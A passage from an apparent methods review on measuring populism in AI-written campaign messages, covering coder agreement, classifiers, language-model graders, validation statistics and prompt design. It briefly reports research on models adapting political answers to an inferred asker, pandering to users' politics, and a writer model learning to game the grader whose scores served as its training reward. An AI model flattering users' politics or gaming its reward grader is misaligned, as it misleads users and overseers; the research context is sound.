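
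The students first labelled some of the speeches independently, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.751, then divided up the rest. They had particular trouble labelling statements about the media and corruption. Under the codebook, an attack on journalists is anti-elitist if the speaker treats them as part of an establishment that opposes the people, but a complaint about one false story would not count.

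The expert who had trained the students later relabelled the 14 speeches that the researchers had set aside for testing. Against the expert's labels, the students had a macro-F1 of 0.737. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each label, and the neutral label raises it here because nearly every sentence is neutral, which makes that label easy. The students' F1 was 0.975 for neutral sentences, 0.658 for anti-elitism and 0.577 for people-centrism. The last two figures are much better measures of how well the students recognised populism.

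A RoBERTa-based classifier trained on the students' labels agreed with the expert better than the students did, with a macro-F1 of 0.800. Training on many examples may have averaged out individual students' mistakes. But the expert had taught the students, so all of these labels reflect one person's reading of populism, and a high score shows only that the classifier reproduces that reading.

The researchers also trained a much simpler program that used only words and short phrases. Even though it was fitted to one speaker, it did considerably worse than RoBERTa, which used the whole sentence. Measured against the students' labels, its F1 was 0.531 for anti-elitism and 0.385 for people-centrism, compared with 0.661 and 0.602 for RoBERTa. Its best clues to anti-elitism were "donors", "establishment", "insiders", "rigged" and "special interests", and its best clues to people-centrism included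 "the American people", "for you" and "forgotten".

RoBERTa also relied on certain words, often labelling neutral sentences as populist because they contained "American", "people", "crooked" or "Hillary". Hillary Clinton was Trump's opponent, so the classifier had partly learned whom Trump attacked. Including as many as seven preceding sentences as context made its performance slightly worse.

The classifier didn't transfer well to other politicians. On translated speeches by five European leaders, its macro-F1 fell from 0.746 to 0.508, while language models that had only received instructions did about as well on these speeches as on Trump's. Before using this classifier on AI-written messages, a researcher would need to label some of them by hand to check whether it still worked.

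### What rarity means for short messages

The average speech in the Trump dataset has about 215 sentences, of which 16 are populist. An AI-written campaign message may have ten sentences or fewer. If someone drew sentences at random from Trump's speeches to make messages of that length, many would contain no populism:

| Sentences in the message | No populist sentence | No sentence with both components |
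|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 96% |
| 10 | 46% | 86% |
| 215 | Almost never | 4% |

Real excerpts would probably score zero even more often, because populist sentences tend to occur together. A score of zero for one short message is therefore weak evidence about the model that wrote it. Researchers should compare averages across many messages from each model.

Mistakes also matter more in short texts. One wrong label changes the share of populist sentences by 10 percentage points in a ten-sentence message, but by less than half a point in an average Trump speech.

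The share of people-centric sentences also varies within a speech. In a larger collection of Trump's speeches, Chalkidis and colleagues found that nearly 40% of these sentences came in the last fifth, where candidates usually ask for support. A short appeal for votes resembles that last fifth more than the long policy passages before it. Comparing a model's appeal with the average for Trump's whole speeches could therefore make the model look more people-centric than Trump only because the appeal lacks policy passages.

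### The Populism Discourse Index

Chalkidis and colleagues score sentences with the Populism Discourse Index, which Aslanidis first devised for clauses. They first remove sentences of one or two words and those that begin with "Thank". A sentence then gets 1 point if it is either anti-elitist or people-centric, and 3 points if it is both. If an anti-elitist sentence stands next to a people-centric one, each gets 1.5 points instead of 1, so the pair scores the same as one sentence containing both components. The index is the total score divided by the number of sentences.

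This invented message shows the calculation:

| Sentence | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "Electricity bills in this state rose 30% last year." | Neutral | 0 |
| "The honest people who pay them should run this state, and the insiders on the utility board have robbed them." | Both | 3 |
| "I have read the board's contracts." | Neutral | 0 |
| "Two of them run until 2040." | Neutral | 0 |
| "The whole system is rigged for the insiders." | Anti-elitism | 1.5 |
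| "The people must take it back." | People-centrism | 1.5 |
| "My bill would put every contract out to tender." | Neutral | 0 |
| "It would save a typical household $200 a year." | Neutral | 0 |
| "The lobbyists write the rules here for themselves." | Anti-elitism | 1 |
| "Please vote on Tuesday." | Neutral | 0 |

The total is 7 points, and the index is 7/10, or 0.70.

Punctuation can change the result. If the writer had put a full stop after "should run this state", the two halves would have scored 1.5 points each, and the index would have been 7/11, or 0.64. With a neutral sentence between them, the halves would have scored only 1 point each, and the index would have been 6/12, or 0.50. The bonus for neighbouring sentences has little effect in Trump's speeches, where it affected 0.06% of sentences, but it can change the index considerably in a ten-sentence message.

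Erhard and colleagues suggest a stricter calculation that multiplies the average for anti-elitism by the average for people-centrism. With yes-or-no labels, the message would score 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06.

As defined, the index can't exceed 3, because no sentence can earn more than 3 points. Yet the reported average for Trump's speeches in the 2016 general election is 6.30. Chalkidis and colleagues published a conference version in March 2026 with the same formula and averages and no mention of rescaling.

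The most likely explanation is that they multiplied the index by 100. The students' labels allow a rough check. The 228 sentences with both components score three points each and the 887 with only one score one point each, for a total of 1,571 points across 15,025 sentences. The index is therefore 0.105 before any bonuses, or 10.5 after multiplying by 100. The figure of 6.30 comes from a larger set of speeches labeled by the classifier, so an exact match isn't expected, but the two figures are of similar size.

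Rescaling wouldn't affect comparisons between Trump's campaigns, because every average would change by the same factor, but it would affect comparisons between Trump and a language model. If the factor is 100, the message about electricity bills scores 70, eleven times Trump's average in the 2016 general election. Without rescaling, a researcher would compare 0.70 with 6.30 and conclude that the message was far less populist than Trump. Even from the correct comparison, a researcher could learn little about a single message, because a short text can easily reach four populist sentences in ten, a rate that is very hard to sustain for an hour.

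### Classifiers that learn the party

PopBERT and the Trump classifier each needed either months of hand labelling or a team of trained students. In 2022, Jessica Di Cocco and Bernardo Monechi tried to avoid this work by labelling texts according to the party they came from. Jankowski and Huber judged this method unsuitable for scoring texts.

Di Cocco and Monechi collected 268 manifestos, containing about 244,000 sentences, from six western European countries. They labelled a sentence as populist if its party appeared in the PopuList, an expert classification of European parties. For each country, they trained a classifier on 70% of the sentences and applied it to the other 30%. A manifesto's populism score was the share of its sentences in that 30% that the classifier attributed to a populist party. These scores correlated strongly with expert surveys.

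Most sentences from a populist party aren't populist, but a promise to repair bicycle lanes gets the same label as an attack on the corrupt elite. The classifier can therefore do well by recognising the party from any clue. In Germany, the most useful clues were "link" and "afd", from the names of the two parties labelled populist, the Left Party and Alternative for Germany (AfD). The classifier labelled every test sentence containing "afd" as populist. When Jankowski and Huber excluded AfD sentences containing the party's name, the party's populism score fell from 0.21 to 0.07.

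In Spain, four of the five most useful words were Catalan because the only Catalan manifestos came from a party labelled populist, which scored 0.94.

The other three leading words in Germany were "public", "social" and "employed". Most of the German sentences labelled populist came from the Left Party, so the classifier had learned to associate populism with ordinary left-wing policy. A moderate social democrat would have received a higher populism score for writing about public services. A measure of rhetoric should avoid this kind of partisan error, and the strong correlation with expert surveys didn't reveal it.

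Labelling errors in the Austrian data made the problem clearer. Only 4 of the 27 manifestos had the correct party label. All those labelled as the populist Freedom Party's were written by the Social Democrats or the People's Party, which aren't populist. The "Freedom Party" still received high populism scores.

Jankowski and Huber then deliberately repeated the mistake by randomly shuffling the party labels among each country's manifestos, retraining the classifier and calculating new scores. They did this 500 times per country. The scores from the shuffled data still had an average correlation of 0.69 with an expert survey. Each manifesto had sentences in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could learn to recognise the document regardless of its content. If a manifesto had a populist party's label, that party got a high score, which appeared to match the experts' ratings.

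Di Cocco and Monechi called their score a proxy for populism, meaning an indirect indicator. Jankowski and Huber reply that even a proxy should rise and fall with what it stands for, and they found no correlation between changes in a party's score over time and changes in its expert ratings. In France and the Netherlands, the real manifestos produced clearly higher correlations than the shuffled ones. But this may mean only that the classifier was better at telling those parties apart, as four of the five leading Dutch words were party names.

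The criticism doesn't apply to every trained classifier. Jankowski and Huber trace many of the faults to the decision not to label individual sentences or paragraphs. They cite work by Yaoyao Dai and Alexander Kustov, who labeled paragraphs by hand, as evidence that classifiers can identify populism.

Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI-written text. They might ask a model to write as various parties, label the output by party and train a classifier on it. The classifier could then learn to treat "border" as populist and "pension" as not populist, or the reverse. Researchers could help expose this by testing the classifier on parties absent from the training data, or by deleting party names and checking how far the scores fall.

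### Stock phrases in AI-written messages

Word lists are especially likely to fail on text from language models, because models reuse stock phrases. Garassino and colleagues noticed this in ChatGPT-4's speeches, and a model asked for a campaign message can easily produce something like this invented one:

> I'm running for the school board to fight for the people of Millbrook. Together we can build schools where no child is forgotten. I'll work with parents, teachers and members of both parties, and I want to thank the outgoing board for its service.

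"The people" and "forgotten" are among the phrases that most helped the simple program spot people-centrism in Trump's speeches. This message contains both, but it opposes no elite and thanks those in charge.

Some other invented sentences show how a list built from Trump's favourite phrases would go wrong:

| Sentence | Listed words | A reader's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Our donors gave 400 winter coats to the school." | donors | Neutral |
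| "The vote was not rigged, and I congratulate the winner." | rigged | Neutral |
| "The insiders' guide to the new bus routes is on our website." | insiders | Neutral |
| "The gentlemen on the hill have eaten your lunch for thirty years, and decent folk like you were too polite to say so." | None | Both components |

Such errors are more damaging in AI text than in speeches by many different politicians. If 400 of a model's 1,000 messages contain "fight for the people", one bad entry in the list produces 400 false positives. Training could also make a model use the phrase more often because audiences like it. Measured populism would then rise even if the model never mentioned an elite.

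Requiring words from both halves of the list would help with the Millbrook message, but it would fail if the next sentence thanked the school's donors. Researchers can read a sample of the hits for each phrase and recalculate the score without that phrase, much as Jankowski and Huber did with "afd". If an apparent rise in populism disappears when they leave out "fight for the people", the model has probably only started repeating a slogan.

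Asking a model for populist sentences doesn't guarantee good examples either. Chalkidis and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and ChatGPT write about 1,200 sentences with one or both components and added them to RoBERTa's training data. The classifier's macro-F1 on Trump's speeches fell from 0.722 to 0.710. When they used only 500 of the sentences, picked by hand, it rose to 0.750.

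## Having a language model do the scoring

Researchers can give a language model a prompt (its instructions) containing the codebook and the text to be scored, and the model returns a number. This method doesn't require a word list or thousands of labelled sentences. The two most detailed tests of it on populism seem to contradict each other. One found that the best models can replace trained coders, and the other found that leading models label populist sentences badly.

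### A training course in one prompt

Jung and colleagues turned Team Populism's training for human coders into a prompt with five parts:

1. The ideational definition of populism, a contrast with pluralism, and four short passages with explanations of the populist elements in each.
2. An explanation of holistic grading, with an example.
3. The scale from 0 to 2, with the six populist categories and their six pluralist counterparts.
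4. Ten anchor speeches, each with its score and the reasoning behind it.
5. Instructions for weighing the evidence and settling on one score.

Seven of the ten anchor speeches came from the original course. The researchers added Tony Abbott's campaign launch in Australia (0.5), a campaign stop by Ted Cruz in the United States (0.8) and Andrés Manuel López Obrador's inauguration in Mexico (1.3). With all ten speeches, the prompt is about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Jung and colleagues warn that some models perform worse as their input gets longer.

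The prompt instructs the model to reason step by step before scoring, as in the worked examples. Researchers can then check this reasoning for mistakes, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its score that way. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that large models sometimes fall back on patterns from their training, whatever the prompt contains. Tamaki and Jung have published the prompt and code in *Large Language Model Prompt*, so others can repeat the procedure.

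The test used twelve speeches, four each by David Cameron, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Milo Đukanović. Ten models or model settings scored every speech five times, and the researchers compared the results with the average score from two or three human coders.

### Agreement with the human scores

Their main measure was Lin's concordance correlation. An ordinary correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a grader that gave every speech exactly half its human score would get a perfect 1. Concordance also penalises differences in level and spread:

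concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of human scores + variance of model scores + squared difference between the two averages)

On these twelve speeches, the grader that halved everything would have a concordance of about 0.73. The actual results varied widely:

| Model | Concordance with humans | Alpha, five runs plus human average | Alpha, five runs only | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
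| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.894 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.672 | 0.804 | 0.914 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.460 | 0.646 | 0.872 | 0.41 |

Qwen3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Its result shows that researchers can get good scores without depending on a company's hosted service.

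Consistency across runs is weak evidence of accuracy. Llama 4 Scout's five runs agreed fairly well with each other, but their average score for Erdoğan's campaign speech was 0.20, while the human coders all gave it 2. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most consistent grader but was less accurate than GPT-5 with high reasoning.

The alphas in the third column are also inflated. Each speech has five scores from the model and one average human score, which make fifteen pairs, and ten of those pairs compare the model with itself. Concordance better measures the model's agreement with people.

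Repeated runs are still worth doing because they expose occasional large errors. Qwen3 scored Đukanović's campaign speech between 0 and 0.2 in four runs and 1.1 in the other. The human score was 0.

A model that fails at this task may do well at a similar one. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models with human coders on the partisanship of 250 news segments. Llama 4 Scout's scores accounted for about 75% of the variation in the human scores, compared with 82% to 84% for the three proprietary models. In the populism test, Llama 4 Scout's figure was 38%. The very long prompt in that test may partly explain the gap, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

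### Scale compression

Most of the models avoided the ends of the scale. GPT-5's averages with high reasoning show the pattern:

| Speech | Human average | GPT-5 average |
|---|---|---|
| Erdoğan, campaign | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Erdoğan, famous | 1.93 | 1.58 |
| Erdoğan, ribbon-cutting | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| Erdoğan, international | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Cameron, campaign | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Đukanović, campaign | 0.00 | 0.16 |

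Jung and colleagues call this scale compression and suggest that the models score cautiously. Random errors also cause some of it, because errors on speeches that deserve a 0 or a 2 can only move the average score towards the middle. That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5, though, as none of its five runs gave Erdoğan's campaign speech more than 1.8.

Compression mostly preserves the order of the speeches but shrinks the differences between their scores. To measure this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts human scores from a model's scores. For GPT-5, the predicted human score is 0.026 + 1.168 × the model's score, which turns 1.70 into 2.01. The researchers used the line only to diagnose compression, but others could use it to correct scores. Without a correction, if training made a model's messages 1 point more populist, GPT-5's scores would rise by only about 0.86. But the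 line is based on twelve speeches by politicians, so researchers would have to fit a new one for short AI-written messages.

### How little twelve speeches can prove

The human coders' alpha was 0 for both Cameron and Đukanović, whose scores hardly varied. If we calculate it over all twelve speeches together, it is about 0.94. The coders' disagreements are the same in both calculations, but adding Erdoğan's high scores increases the disagreement expected by chance, so the actual disagreements are small by comparison.

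Erdoğan's scores raise the models' figures in the same way. Three of his speeches have human scores between 1.73 and 2. The other nine speeches in the test score 0.5 or below, and six of them score exactly 0. A rule that gave 2 to those three speeches and 0 to everything else would have a concordance of 0.98, higher than any model's.

Among the nine low-scoring speeches, GPT-5's average scores have almost no correlation with the human averages (about 0.01), mainly because of Đukanović's famous speech. One coder scored it 0 and the other scored it 1. GPT-5 scored it 0 every time, which matched the first coder but was half a point below the human average.

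The test therefore shows that the best models can tell a strongly populist speech from one with little or no populism, but not that they can tell a speech scored 0.6 from one scored 1.2, because no speech in the test had a human score between 0.5 and 1.73. Many campaign messages probably fall in that range, including the statement about the toll bridge, which a coder might score at 1.0.

Individual scores are also less precise than the averages suggest. The researchers estimated that in the best runs of GPT-5 and Qwen3, about 95% of errors would fall between 0.5 points too low and 0.3 points too high, on a scale that spans two points.

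### Labelling one sentence at a time

Chalkidis and colleagues gave language models a short definition of populism and asked them to label sentences from Trump's 2016 speeches as neutral, anti-elitist, people-centric or both. They compared the labels with those of the trained students. They gave some models only the prompt and fine-tuned others, training them further on sentences the students had already labelled.

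| Grader | Fine-tuned? | F1, anti-elitism | F1, people-centrism | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels in realistic proportions | No | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.461 | 0.201 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 0.513 | 0.306 | 0.574 |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 0.491 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 0.674 | 0.575 | 0.740 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 0.661 | 0.602 | 0.746 |

GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.503 is worse than it looks, because even random labels get 0.350 when the neutral label is so easy. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, and Qwen3 both did much better than GPT-4.1 after training on the students' labels. The students' mistakes don't fully explain the prompted models' low scores, since the best prompted version of Gemini reached only 0.633 when the expert relabelled the test speeches.

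The main problem was over-labelling. In Chalkidis and colleagues' comparison of speakers, Gemini labelled 20.2% of Trump's sentences as populist, while the students labelled 7.0%. At most, about a third of Gemini's populist labels could have matched the students'.

Letting Gemini reason before answering lowered its macro-F1 from 0.574 to 0.523. Reasoning changed the label from neutral to populist for 9% of all sentences, and from populist to neutral for only 3%. The researchers call this "overthinking".

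Telling Gemini how common each label was (for example, that 92% of sentences were neutral) raised its macro-F1 to 0.620, because it then labelled another 5% of sentences as neutral. Giving it 128 labelled examples had about the same effect, and doing both raised its macro-F1 to 0.628.

Telling a grader what proportion of sentences to expect in each category is risky when the aim is to detect change. Suppose researchers tell it that 92% of sentences are neutral, then have it score messages a model wrote before and after training. If training doubled the number of populist sentences, the 92% figure is wrong for the second set and biases the grader towards missing the increase. Labelled examples are safer because they illustrate the categories without stating how common each one is, as long as the prompt makes clear that their proportions aren't typical.

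### Why both results can be right

A grader can label individual sentences badly and still rank speakers well. Chalkidis and colleagues also had people and Gemini label speeches by five European politicians. The share of sentences with a populist label was as follows:

| Speaker | Human coders | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Alexis Tsipras | 26.8% | 48.3% |
| Marine Le Pen | 13.2% | 37.8% |
| Éric Zemmour | 9.6% | 22.8% |
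| Donald Trump | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| Herbert Kickl | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| Alice Weidel | 1.2% | 9.9% |

Gemini's percentages are far too high, but it ranks the six speakers in the same order as the humans do, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.96. The best models in Jung and colleagues' test had correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. Much of the apparent contradiction between the studies arises because they evaluated similar models in different ways. Six speakers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the comparison shows how errors on single sentences can partly cancel out in a total.

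Comparing speakers doesn't completely cancel out over-labelling, which shrinks the relative differences between them. Tsipras used populist sentences 22 times as often as Weidel by the human count, but only about 5 times as often by Gemini's. Scale compression similarly shrinks differences between speeches.

The studies also measure performance differently. Concordance is high when a grader separates a few extreme speeches from the rest. F1 for a rare label falls quickly as false alarms increase, and more than nine in ten sentences in the Trump speeches were neutral, which left many chances for false alarms.

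The graders also had different information. Jung and colleagues' models read whole speeches and ten anchors with explanations, while the models in the main sentence test received a brief definition and one sentence at a time. The students had read the whole speech before labelling each one, so they usually knew whom a word like "they" referred to. However, when Chalkidis and colleagues added up to five preceding sentences to the prompt, Qwen3's macro-F1 dropped from 0.582 to 0.472. They suspect that the model labelled neutral sentences as populist because a nearby sentence was populist.

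Reasoning helped models score whole speeches but made them worse at scoring single sentences. This may be because a model reasoning about a whole speech will find evidence that the speech isn't populist, such as a fair account of the other side, whereas a single sentence rarely contains any. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies used different models, which could also explain the difference.

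A prompted grader is therefore more trustworthy for comparing the average scores of large batches of AI-written messages than for deciding whether a particular message or sentence is populist. Neither study tested texts the length of a 150-word campaign message, which is closer in length to a sentence than to a speech.

### Component scores and newer models

Researchers can ask a grader to score people-centrism, anti-elitism and Manichaean framing separately. Benoit and Werner, in *Measuring Populism and its Sub-Dimensions Using Large Language Models*, report that models can identify these components accurately even when populist statements are rare. They check the overall scores against expert surveys and the component scores against human coding. The comparison with human coding is more useful for AI-written messages, because no expert survey covers them. Their conference abstract gives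 no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the method avoids the over-labelling that Chalkidis and colleagues found.

Language models have done well at a related task, scoring parties' policy positions from their manifestos. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) had several models read each manifesto whole and summarise what it said on an issue before scoring the party's position. The models' average scores correlated highly with expert ratings. This result may not carry over to populism, because readers often have to infer populism, while a party usually states its position on an issue such as taxes openly.

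In *Populism Redux*, Werner also uses models to track Manichaean rhetoric by itself, and finds that it has become more prominent and more violent in populist leaders' speeches since 1990.

The populism tests described above used models from 2025. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on terrorism, hate speech and four other disputed concepts. To find out whether a grader applies the definition in its prompt or its own idea of the concept, they had each model label the same texts under competing definitions and under paraphrases of a single definition.

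Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing them changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. Switching had the larger effect for every concept and model, by a factor of 1.8 to 7, so the models were using the definitions. But in some cases wording alone changed a fifth of the labels. The 61% is misleading because it comes from one-sentence news claims that lacked the information some definitions required, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave nearly all of them the same label.

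A change in the labels doesn't prove that the right labels changed, so for populism, researchers can make the test stricter by predicting which texts' scores should change. For example, the right-wing passage about rents in the invented city election should score close to 0 under a definition that requires Manichaean framing and about 0.7 under one that doesn't. The left-wing passage meets both definitions, so its score should stay the same. A grader that gives the right-wing passage the same score under both definitions isn't applying the definitions it was given.

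### When a model grades a model's writing

Both populism studies tested graders on politicians' speeches. Grading text from language models adds the risk of self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour text that it or a closely related model wrote. In an essay contest, self-preference would raise the scores of the grader's own essays, but its effect on populism scores is harder to predict. A grader that treats populism as a fault might give text that resembles its own too low a populism score.

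To check for this, researchers can have two models write messages, have both models grade all of them, and give a sample to human coders who don't know which model wrote what. The averages might look like this invented example:

| | Graded by model A | Graded by model B | Human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by model A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Written by model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Each grader matches the human coders on the other model's messages but scores its own messages 0.20 too low. Researchers who used only grader A would conclude that model B was much more populist, while those who used only grader B would conclude the reverse. The human coders scored model B as slightly more populist. Without the human scores, researchers who used both graders would know that the results conflicted but not which were more accurate.

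If researchers can use only one grader, it should come from a different developer than the models it grades. It also shouldn't be a model whose scores served as the reward in training the writer, because the writer may have learned to produce text that scores well with that grader.

A grader could also appear accurate because it learned a leader's reputation in training. Speeches by Erdoğan and Cameron are widely available online, and so is commentary on whether the two men are populists. The Global Populism Database was public before the models were trained, so their training data may even have included the human scores.

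The results give some evidence that the models weren't scoring by reputation alone. A grader that did so, giving 2 to everything by Erdoğan and 0 to everyone else, would have a concordance of about 0.81. The best models had a higher concordance because they gave Erdoğan's international speech a low score. But the results don't rule out memory of individual speeches, or a smaller effect of reputation on closer cases.

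To check whether names affect the score, researchers can replace those of the speaker, the parties and the country with invented ones. They should also ask the model to guess the speaker, since a famous passage may be recognisable without any names. The most convincing check uses speeches given after the model's training data ends (September 2024 for GPT-5).

A new AI-written message can't be in the grader's training data, but if it names a real candidate, that candidate's reputation can still affect the score. Tests on famous speeches also overstate how accurate the grader will be on new messages if those speeches were in its training data. A grader that had seen Erdoğan's speeches in training would not have that advantage with a message by an unknown school board candidate.

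A grader may also score the same message differently over time, because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. Changing the settings can matter too. Erdoğan's international speech averaged 0.18 from GPT-5 with high reasoning and 0.58 with minimal reasoning. If a team scored one batch of messages in March and another in September, such a difference could look like a change in the writer.

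Researchers should record the grading model's exact version and settings, and score all the messages they want to compare in one session, in mixed order. For longer projects, they can keep a fixed set of human-coded messages and score it again each time they use the grader. If the set's scores change, the grader has changed. An open-weight model makes it easier to keep the grader the same, because researchers can save a copy.

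### Validating the grader on the actual messages

These checks don't show how accurate a grader is on a new collection of messages. To measure that, researchers need human scores for a sample of those messages. Suppose they have 10,000 campaign messages, half from a model before some training and half from the same model after it. They could draw 300 at random from each half. At least two trained coders would score all 600 independently, without seeing the grader's scores or knowing which version of the model wrote each message.

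The researchers should finish the prompt before they look at these scores. If they want to revise it, they need a separate batch of coded messages, because a prompt adjusted to fit the 600 would look more accurate on them than it is on the other 9,400.

Researchers should then report agreement for each component, first between the human coders and then between the coders and the grader. A single figure for populism can hide poor performance on one component. GPT-4.1's F1 in the Trump speeches was more than twice as high for anti-elitism as for people-centrism, so a score based on its labels would mostly have reflected attacks on elites. Demagoguery items need their own agreement figures, because success with populism is no evidence that a grader can recognise scapegoating.

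The human-coded sample can also correct errors in the grader's average score. The corrected average is the grader's average over all messages, plus the average of the human score minus the grader score in the sample. For example, suppose the grader averages 0.42 over all 5,000 messages from one version. If the grader averages 0.40 in the sample of 300 and the coders average 0.31, the corrected average is 0.42 − 0.09, or 0.33. If the differences in the sample have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% interval is roughly 0.30 to 0.36.

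This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. Mamaev and colleagues explain that its confidence intervals remain valid however inaccurate the machine's labels are, provided that every text had a known chance of being sampled and that experts can determine the right label. For populism, experts can determine the right label only relative to a codebook. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) notes that estimates from machine labels alone have no such guarantee.

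For yes-or-no labels, the researchers need the grader's recall and its false-alarm rate, the share of non-populist messages that it flags. How many of its flags are right depends on how common populism is. Take a grader with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Messages that are populist | Correct flags per 1,000 messages | False alarms per 1,000 messages | Share of flags that are correct |
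|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

A language model grader can perform very well on a test set with equal numbers of populist and ordinary messages, yet be wrong about most of the messages it flags in a collection where only 5% are populist. Researchers should therefore report precision and F1 at the proportion of populist messages they expect in use.

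Rare categories also require larger samples. If 5% of 300 messages are populist, the sample contains only 15 populist messages. A grader that finds 12 of them has an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 96%. Coding extra messages that the grader flagged helps to estimate precision. To estimate recall, coders also have to read many messages that it didn't flag, to find the cases it missed. If the researchers sample some kinds of message more heavily than others, they must weight the results to match the full collection.

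Researchers can use the grader's error rates to estimate the true share of populist messages as (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate). Suppose the grader has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and flags 10% of messages before training and 13% afterwards. The estimated true shares are then 6.7% and 10.7%, an increase of 60%, while the flagged share rose by only 30%. But this correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both versions of the model. If training taught the model a slogan that the grader wrongly flags as populist, the false-alarm rate might rise from 5% to 8%. The true share after training would then be 6.9%, and nearly all of the increase in flagged messages would be false alarms.

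## Collecting the AI-written messages to be scored

A model's score depends on what researchers ask it to write, and sometimes on who seems to be asking, even if the grader is perfectly accurate. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only the asker's stated identity. All six leaned left at baseline, but they conclude that such tests partly capture how models adapt to the person asking. A request for a campaign message can also contain clues about who is asking. A populism score of 0.6 therefore means little unless researchers also describe the conditions under which the model wrote.

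### Four conditions

Suppose a county plans to close the fire station in a town called Alder Creek, and researchers want messages from a candidate who opposes the closure. They could collect them under four conditions:

| Condition | Example | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Populism requested | "Write a populist campaign message against closing the fire station." | The model can write populism and doesn't refuse |
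| Populism implied by a persona or party | The same request without "populist", for a named politician or party | The model associates that politician or party with populism |
| Populism unasked | "Write a campaign message against closing the fire station." | The model tends to write this way by default |
| Populism after tuning for approval | The unasked request, before and after training on an audience's choices | If the score rose, the training made the model more populist |

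Results from persona prompts are the hardest to interpret. Garassino and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to imagine being a particular politician at a rally, gave it the opening lines of a real speech and asked it to continue. Any populism in the continuation could come from those lines, from what the model had learned about the politician or from how it usually writes speeches. Giving the model more detail about a person doesn't necessarily help. Nudo (2025) found that simulated social media users became more coherent but less realistic when the model had more of a real user's history. The posts were stereotyped and exaggerated, more so for right-leaning users. Part of a persona score may therefore measure the model's caricature of a party, so researchers should run the same request without the persona for comparison.

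The unasked condition isn't neutral either, because campaign messages are meant to persuade and the request supplies something to oppose. Researchers could also request a plain explanation of the closure to see how much of the populism comes from the genre. For the tuned condition, they need to run the same prompts before and after training, as El and Zou did. In that experiment, GPT-4o flagged 23% to 27% of the campaign statements as populist even before tuning.

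### Writing the prompts

A single prompt is a poor basis for a claim about a model, because the prompt's wording may have an unusual effect. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) searched published chatbot conversations for requests for help writing about politics, and annotators replaced each topic with a blank. One user had asked for a positive "poeem" about Trump's indictment. The annotators kept the misspelling but removed "positive", so that the researchers could control the slant. The researchers then combined 3,916 of these templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, positive and negative version, to produce 2.49 million prompts.

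The results show why researchers should use the same topics in every condition. The more consistently GPT-4o-mini favoured something under a neutral prompt, the harder it was to make the model write against it. A model asked for a populist attack on a policy might therefore write a weak message because it favours the policy, not because it avoids populism.

Many of these templates are for essays, papers and stories, so researchers studying campaign messages would have to select suitable ones or collect their own. With the slant removed, the prompts also no longer represent what people ask for. To estimate how much populism voters receive from models, researchers would have to keep the original requests and weight them by how common they are.

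When researchers ask a model for messages, they need to choose the length as carefully as the wording. For *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) collected 447,778 speeches from the UK Parliament to compare with speeches by language models. The human speeches averaged 223 words, but half had 99 words or fewer. If researchers asked a model for 223 words every time, its speeches would be longer than most real ones. They could instead base the length and topic of each request on a different human text.

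The language of the prompt and the country it concerns can also affect the messages. Garassino and colleagues wrote English prompts for speeches in French and Italian because earlier research suggested that ChatGPT worked best with English instructions. An Italian campaign worker would probably write the prompt in Italian and might get a different speech. Röttger and colleagues found that the models they tested differed most on Chinese politics. Qwen, a Chinese model, was often neutral about internet restrictions in China, while the others were critical. A model might also attack one country's elite more readily than another's, so results from American messages may not apply elsewhere.

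Technical settings also affect the text. Halterman (2023), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, had GPT-2 write tweets about the war in Ukraine under 56 combinations of settings, then trained a classifier to distinguish them from real ones. Its accuracy ranged from 64% to 98%, so some settings produced much more realistic tweets than others. As with the grader, researchers should record the writing model's version, settings and any standing instructions.

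Earlier messages in a conversation can influence later ones. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of whether ChatGPT and Grok present different political realities to users whose politics they can infer from the conversation. Unless researchers are studying this effect, they should request each message in a new conversation with any memory feature turned off.

### Refusals and hedged messages

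Models sometimes refuse to write political messages, and leaving out the refusals can reverse a comparison. Suppose researchers ask two models for 1,000 populist messages each:

| | Refusals | Messages written | Populist messages | Share of messages written | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 600 | 480 | 80% | 48% |
| Model B | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 60% |

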